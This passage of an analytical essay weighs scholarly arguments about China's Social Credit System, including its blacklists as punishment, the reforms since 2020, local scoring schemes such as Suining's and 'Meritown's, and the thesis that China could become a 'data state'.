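Chen goes further than the joint article in a 2024 article he wrote alone for *The China Review*. He argues that the restrictions on trust-breaking people amount to punishment and that officials should have to justify them as such. He tests the restrictions against two liberal principles, which he says have generally guided China's reforms of punitive powers since 1980. The first is that the state should punish people only for conduct they are to blame for, and the second is that the punishment should be proportionate to the aims of retribution and deterrence.

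Chen finds that many of the restrictions break both principles, even after the government revised its policy in 2020. Officials disregard blameworthiness and put too much weight on deterrence, without reliable predictions of who will do wrong. He sees two illiberal tendencies behind this: using harsh punishment for social control, and relying on data to judge people's worth or riskiness, which means treating a statistical correlation as a moral reason. The blacklists fit the first description well but the second more loosely, because a court does not need statistics to find that someone has defaulted. The second would fully apply if officials began to punish people based on risk scores. Chen proposes discarding the concept of "trustworthiness" and taking seriously people's capacity to understand and choose.

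Courts have denied people a hearing over public naming because they don't regard it as a penalty. They would find that reasoning much harder to defend if they accepted Chen's view that the restrictions are punishments.

Chen's shorter essay, *A Déjà Vu?*, compares the system with Legalism, the school of thought that guided the Qin state and then China's first unified dynasty. Legalists believed that people are essentially bad and that a ruler can direct them only through reward and, far more often, punishment. They favoured harsh penalties for small offences, to frighten people away from larger ones. Chen counted 38 national memoranda on joint punishments and only five on rewards, and noted that the Credit China website published monthly figures on the people punished but rarely updated those on rewards. He thinks that sharing data across the country would deter people faster and on a larger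 scale than the Legalists could.

The likeness is real, but it does not show that officials took their ideas from the Legalists, since governments with no Legalist past also punish more readily than they reward. Chen also calls his own essay sketchy. The comparison is most useful for answering the claim that the system is a moral project. Chen observes that emperors also said they used penalties to support moral education, and that under the founder of the Ming dynasty this led to extensive use of harsh penalties.

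### Reform since 2020

The government knew about many of these problems. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, warned of an "acute risk" that credit would become an arbitrary term with disproportionate punishments attached. It added that officials were aware of this and had begun to improve definitions and credit repair. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office told agencies to respect proportionality and not to punish minor faults harshly. Shanghai and Henan had already included a similar requirement in their local regulations.

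Cheung and Chen call such steps policy gestures, because the government kept combined punishments as the core of the system and trustworthiness as its foundation. A proportionality rule is also hard to apply in practice, because the ticket office that turns the noodle seller away has no discretion. The rule can only work earlier, when agencies decide which restrictions go with which conduct, or when a court or regulator decides whom to list. If officials applied it seriously at those two points, it would answer much of the objection about smokers. It would do less about the customs example, where the burden may be small but is unrelated to the offence.

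Later central policy has dealt mainly with legality. The 2025 catalogue of what may go on a credit record and that year's central guidance address part of the complaint about agencies inventing their own grounds. Neither these documents nor Chaoyang's 2026 regulations remove the label.

A national statute would settle whether punishment by shared blacklist has a legal basis, and the government published a draft for comment in November 2022. The draft has not become law, and the national legislature's 2026 work plan, as amended in April, does not list it for further review, for a first reading or among the named projects in preparation.

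Cheung and Chen do not expect much from a statute. An earlier expert draft commissioned by the planning agency kept the same definition of credit, and a law based on it would give the memoranda's punishments a proper legal form without restoring the link to liability. They say that the purpose of combined punishments "necessarily defeats" any serious attempt to make them proportionate. That claim is too strong, because a legislature could require every restriction to have some connection with the offence, as laws elsewhere do when they stop people convicted of fraud from running companies. Cheung and Chen could fairly reply that such a law would abolish most of the scheme, since its motto is that those who break trust in one matter should meet obstacles everywhere.

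There are signs that the legislature's lawyers might support a rule of that kind. Under a procedure called recording and review, citizens can ask the legislature's staff to examine rules that conflict with higher law. Changhao's *2025 Recording & Review Report* describes a challenge to a Shanghai rule that denied permanent local residency to applicants with any criminal record. The reviewers concluded that restrictions on people who have served a criminal punishment must be genuinely necessary and limited in scope, and that this one also had no basis in higher-level legislation. Shanghai repealed it in November 2025. The decision does not cover blacklists, but it would be odd to protect convicted criminals from sweeping restrictions and not protect people blacklisted for smoking on a train. However, all the cases Changhao describes concern local rules, while the rail notice and the main memoranda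 are national.

Individual bankruptcy, a reform outside the Social Credit System, could help the noodle seller most. China's 2007 bankruptcy statute covers enterprises. In August 2026 lawmakers began to review a second draft of its revision, which refines proposed rules on individual bankruptcy, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026). A bankruptcy court has to look into what a debtor owns and whether he has been honest about it. If the final law gives people like the noodle seller access to such a procedure, a court would finally have to find out whether he can't pay or won't.

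## Is China becoming a data state?

Cheung and Chen think the Social Credit System is likely to turn China into a "data state" if officials fully integrate the system's financial rating, law enforcement and moral promotion, and connect all of this to the state's other data-driven programmes. In such a state, people would have little room to defend their autonomy.

They describe the system as still "in its fledgling stage" and do not claim that China is already a data state. The system's fragmentation today therefore does not refute their argument. Evidence that it will stay fragmented would be a better objection.

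### The data self and the bio-self

Cheung and Chen describe a data state as having two features. First, the authorities monitor and evaluate almost everything about people that matters to the state, from their honesty to their dealings with officials. Second, a person's "data self", the identity a system builds entirely from data about them, dominates their "bio-self", the natural person.

Suppose a woman runs a good bakery, looks after her parents and once evaded a tax payment. Her data self may be little more than a business licence and a tax penalty. If banks, licensing offices and employers all go by that record, what she can do depends on it, and she has to start living in ways that improve it. Every bureaucracy treats people as files to some extent. How far the data self dominates depends on how many decisions rest on the same record and how hard that record is to escape.

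### How the record could take over

Under the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, people in China must give their real names to get a SIM card, an internet connection or an account with many online services. Their identity card number, which is also their social credit code, links to their tax, social insurance and household registration records. Cheung and Chen conclude that anonymity online is almost impossible. But a common number doesn't show that anyone has combined the records. Estonia's national database includes health records and educational qualifications, as Chen and Grossklags mention in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, and that alone does not make Estonia a data state.

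The link to grid management is more worrying. Under this system, officials divide neighbourhoods and villages into small areas, or grids, where staff collect information about residents, provide services and look out for risks to "social stability". Cheung and Chen report that in some cities software automatically forwards residents' credit records to the agencies that police the grid. In 2021 some richer provinces were planning to combine the two systems further, so that officials could use big data for early warning of threats to public order. The people with the most day-to-day power over a resident would then see her credit record, for a purpose that has little to do with unpaid debts.

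Knight describes a combined pilot scheme, "credit + civilisation + grid + N", that was meant to reduce poverty among farmers in rural Xuzhou, Jiangsu province. Officials collected 36,000 pieces of data and designated 565 people trustworthy and 38 untrustworthy. The trustworthy villagers got access to a special credit line, free health checks and cheaper haircuts. It is unclear whether anything happened to the other 38.

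People may also adapt their behavior to the record, which Cheung and Chen call gamification. In their example, residents of a city in Shandong province could earn points on an ideological training app by reading set texts and doing quizzes, then exchange the points for cheaper bank loans. The app had more than 210,000 users by May 2020. Cheung and Chen think this probably shows that people wanted better credit profiles, but users may have had other reasons, such as pressure from an employer.

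In their view, people cannot free themselves from the system by playing it, because of a "looping effect". The philosopher Ian Hacking used this term for when classifications change the behaviour of the people they describe, and the classifiers then have to revise their categories. If everyone learns to collect points for volunteering, officials can make volunteering worth less. Trying harder to gain points therefore ties people more closely to the record.

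Good evidence shows that officials redraw the categories quickly. Knight found that at least 15 provinces and 19 municipalities changed their social credit rules in response to COVID-19. In Jiangsu, 24 cities and districts did so within a month. This supports only half of the looping argument, because officials were reacting to a virus rather than to people gaming the rules. Chen and Grossklags also doubt that gaming is easy, because the technology is rigid and the central government limits local variation.

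### Other readings of the system

Jeremy Daum and Jamie Horsley, two American specialists in Chinese law, see something much more ordinary. In *Social Credit System and Privacy* (2023), Mo Chen, Engelmann and Grossklags summarise their position: the system is mainly a central collection of administrative data under various regulations, and has little to do with surveillance or comprehensive scoring. (Mo Chen, of the Technical University of Munich, is not Cheung's co-author.)

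A lot of evidence fits this reading. Most citizens and companies are not on any blacklist or redlist. Under Jiangsu's 2021 regulations, officials may call conduct untrustworthy only if the label has a basis in law and a ruling or administrative decision supports it. The records are also often routine, and most don't describe citizens' private lives. Knight reports that by the end of 2021, officials in the city of Wuxi had entered about two million items under a rule requiring them to disclose permits and penalties, and 1.86 million of these concerned licences.

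This is a strong answer to the myth of a score that tracks everything people do, but a weaker one to Cheung and Chen, who accept that officials mostly record breaches of law. They object to what other authorities then do with the record.

Xin Dai's 2018 paper *Toward a Reputation State* treats the system as a way for government to use reputation. A reputation mechanism works by telling people how someone has behaved, so that they can decide whether to deal with him. This explains why officials put so much effort into publicity, which the data state thesis rather neglects. Anyone can search the blacklists without paying or registering, whereas users of the American federal courts' records system need an account and pay by the page. Since 2017 the Credit China website has also published stories about praiseworthy and blameworthy citizens. Chen and colleagues compare all this to the "honour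 rolls" and "critique rolls" that Chinese children know from kindergarten.

Cheung and Chen reply that the system differs from other reputation ratings in its scope and in who sets the standard. That seems right for combined punishments, because when a booking system refuses a debtor a ticket, nobody has read about him and decided not to trust him. Dai may not disagree much, since Chen and Grossklags report that he found the model predominantly state-centred and interventionist.

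Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden University, puts more weight on the system's unevenness. Yu and Creemers write in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* that studies focused on regime type tend to overestimate central coordination and overlook how disorderly local practice is. They say that earlier local attempts to build social credit into everyday life failed, often because of popular discontent, and that the system now works mainly in finance and as a compliance tool.

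Knight, in a Leiden thesis that Creemers co-supervised, explains why the mess persists. The central leadership deliberately divides authority among many departments and localities, partly so that no rival centre of power can form. Local governments try out policies in parallel, which produces new ideas and limits the damage when a pilot goes wrong. This arrangement also leads to duplicated work and incompatible data systems. He thinks that the Party really does want to use technology to see and organise society more precisely, but that it has to do so through a bureaucracy designed to stay fragmented.

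### How much has the state joined up?

Jiangsu is the best place to look for integration because it started early and has one of the most developed provincial systems. Knight reports that its credit centre held 6.9 billion pieces of information by the end of 2020. About 5.6 billion of them concerned individuals, 56 times as many as in 2015, or nearly 90 for each of the roughly 64 million citizens on file. The province had sent 3.5 billion items to the national platform and received 191 million back, and eleven provincial departments had queried its database 14.7 million times.

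These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing is connected, but they are less useful for judging how closely anyone is watching. Jiangsu's annual budget for building the system from 2009 to 2013 was 10 million yuan, about 0.002 per cent of provincial spending, though it later added larger special funds. The group of officials in charge was supposed to meet every six months but met three times between 2015 and 2020.

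A study of 30 blacklist and redlist platforms, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that each had its own server, database design and interface. Some provinces published more than ten types of list, while others published only one blacklist and one redlist. This is decent evidence that provinces built their websites separately, but agencies can exchange records even when their websites differ.

Poor data is not much of a safeguard either. Yu and Creemers note that overworked grid staff sometimes fake records to meet their targets, which they say makes total control less likely. But a person's data self can block her just as effectively when it is based on a faked record.

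### Do low scores carry penalties?

The national blacklists certainly carry penalties, but the local scores are more disputed. The worst early case was in Suining, a poor county in Jiangsu whose Party committee described its residents as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious".

From January 2010, officials in Suining gave each resident 1,000 points and listed 29 acts that would change the total. According to Knight, residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic violation, and 100 for spreading misinformation or libel. Those with more than 970 points got an A and those below 600 got a D, and officials were supposed to use the grades in decisions on licences, government contracts and welfare. In March they published the first results on the front page of the local newspaper. The results covered 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones and included people's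 names and addresses.

Journalists and academics attacked the scheme, and some compared it to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued during their occupation of China. Knight found that officials then reformed the scheme, dropping some deductions and keeping the details secret, although many English-language accounts say the county closed it. Cheung and Chen suggest that the episode may explain why most later programmes offer modest benefits for high scores and rarely specify punishments for low ones.

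Later schemes vary widely. In Suzhou, residents can use "Osmanthus Points" to get cheaper public transport and borrow books without a deposit. Fuzhou's score is voluntary and starts at 500 out of 1,000, according to Digital Asia Hub. Fan Liang, of Duke Kunshan University, found that the same good deed could earn 150 points in Weihai and 60 in Nanyang.

Rongcheng, in Shandong, is probably the city scholars have discussed most. People, companies and other organisations there start with 1,000 points, and the local authority sorts them into six grades from AAA to D. The city's 2019 rules also count improper conduct while petitioning the authorities with a complaint.

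The most detailed study of a scoring programme is by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas (2024), who gave the city the pseudonym "Meritown". According to SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, they coded all 389 rules in the city's 2019 scoring measure, checked them against databases of Chinese law, read 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. The measure has 124 rules that add points and 265 that deduct them.

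The results give both sides some support. Existing law covered 66 per cent of the punishable acts, and 83 per cent of the 71 severe ones that immediately lower a person's grade. Daum and Horsley's reading accounts for those well. But political conduct made up the largest share of the severe offences, at 25 per cent, and two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning local government, which is legal. People with a D grade face police monitoring. The scoring is also a clear case of what Cheung and Chen call decontextualised evaluation, because 300 hours of volunteering earn 50 points, which exactly offsets the penalty for abusing a family member.

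Meritown is unusual. According to the brief, only 19 of about 330 cities have local scoring systems, and the researchers chose Meritown's because it tracks the widest range of behaviour. But it is also a national model, so it is hard to dismiss as a local oddity. It is better evidence of gamification than the Shandong app, because public servants in Meritown must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion. Since 2020, volunteering has been the only way to earn them.

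### Ambition or practice

Much of the disagreement is about whether official plans or present practice is the better guide. Practice is the better guide to China now, and it shows that China is not a data state. Officials hold huge numbers of records and can impose harsh restrictions, but most cities do not score their residents, and most people are not on a blacklist.

Plans matter more for a forecast, and the central government's 2025 guidance shows that it still wants one system that covers everyone. Creemers's earlier *Disrupting the Chinese state* is sensibly cautious about such plans. It argues that new data systems may help the centre overcome fragmentation and poor information, but will probably reproduce the state's existing faults. Since 2021, provinces have had to follow national lists of what to record and how to punish, which they may only supplement. This restrains local schemes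 like Suining's, but it also brings the system closer to the integration that Cheung and Chen fear.

Michelle Miao, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, thinks the change has gone further. In a 2025 article that she summarises in *Rule by Algorithm*, she argues that the Chinese state increasingly governs through algorithms where it once needed law. Algorithms let the central authorities control officials, adjust people's behaviour in real time, and present political choices as neutral technology. Law remains in force, but the authorities can bypass it in politically sensitive areas.

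Cheung's best example is the pandemic health code, which restricted movement without a decision that anyone could appeal. It shows how fast China can build a nationwide system when the leadership cares enough, which is probably the strongest evidence for the data state thesis. Her claim that algorithms carry out the central government's wishes uniformly and remove local discretion is less convincing. In Henan, local officials had bank depositors' codes turned red for their own reasons, and social credit varies too much from city to city to fit her description.

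### The warning to democracies

Cheung and Chen accept that China's system is unique and may not spread, but they think democracies could become data states in another way. They draw on two theorists of digital life to explain how.

Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born German philosopher, argues that people now live in a "digital panopticon" of their own making. The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, and so would police themselves. In Han's version, people willingly give up their data for pleasure and convenience, and feel free while doing it.

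John Cheney-Lippold describes how companies use online behaviour to infer a person's gender, class or race and keep revising the result, which he calls an "algorithmic identity". Governments can do this too, and he argues that American intelligence agencies used communications data to decide who counted as a foreigner, and therefore had no privacy rights, regardless of which passport the person held.

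In China the state steers the collection of data and sets the standards of good conduct, while in Western democracies the collection is mostly private and largely voluntary. Cheung and Chen see a danger that governments will take the data companies have gathered. They point to Edward Snowden's revelations about American and British surveillance, and to a report that at least 27 governments were using telephone companies' data to track people's movements during the pandemic.

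They also concede that people in democracies usually have many data selves, held by different organisations for different purposes, which weakens the comparison. A bad credit rating in Germany may prevent someone from getting a loan, but it does not prevent them from taking a train. As long as those records stay separate, no single data self can dominate.

Courts and legislatures can help limit automated scoring. Cheung and Chen observe that a Chinese citizen who gets an unfair record corrected still cannot challenge the system as a whole, because the state that built it faces no constitutional review. Europeans have more legal protection. The European Court of Justice has treated an automated credit score as a decision in its own right, and the EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring. These are real obstacles, and the article says too little about what courts and legislatures can do.

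They help less against classifications that people never learn about, because nobody can challenge a decision without knowing it exists. They also will not necessarily stop schemes that offer only rewards. In 2022 the Italian city of Bologna introduced an app that rewards residents for "virtuous behaviour", according to Chen and Grossklags. The app is closer to a loyalty card than to a blacklist, but that would change if the city began to consult the same record when deciding who gets housing or a job.
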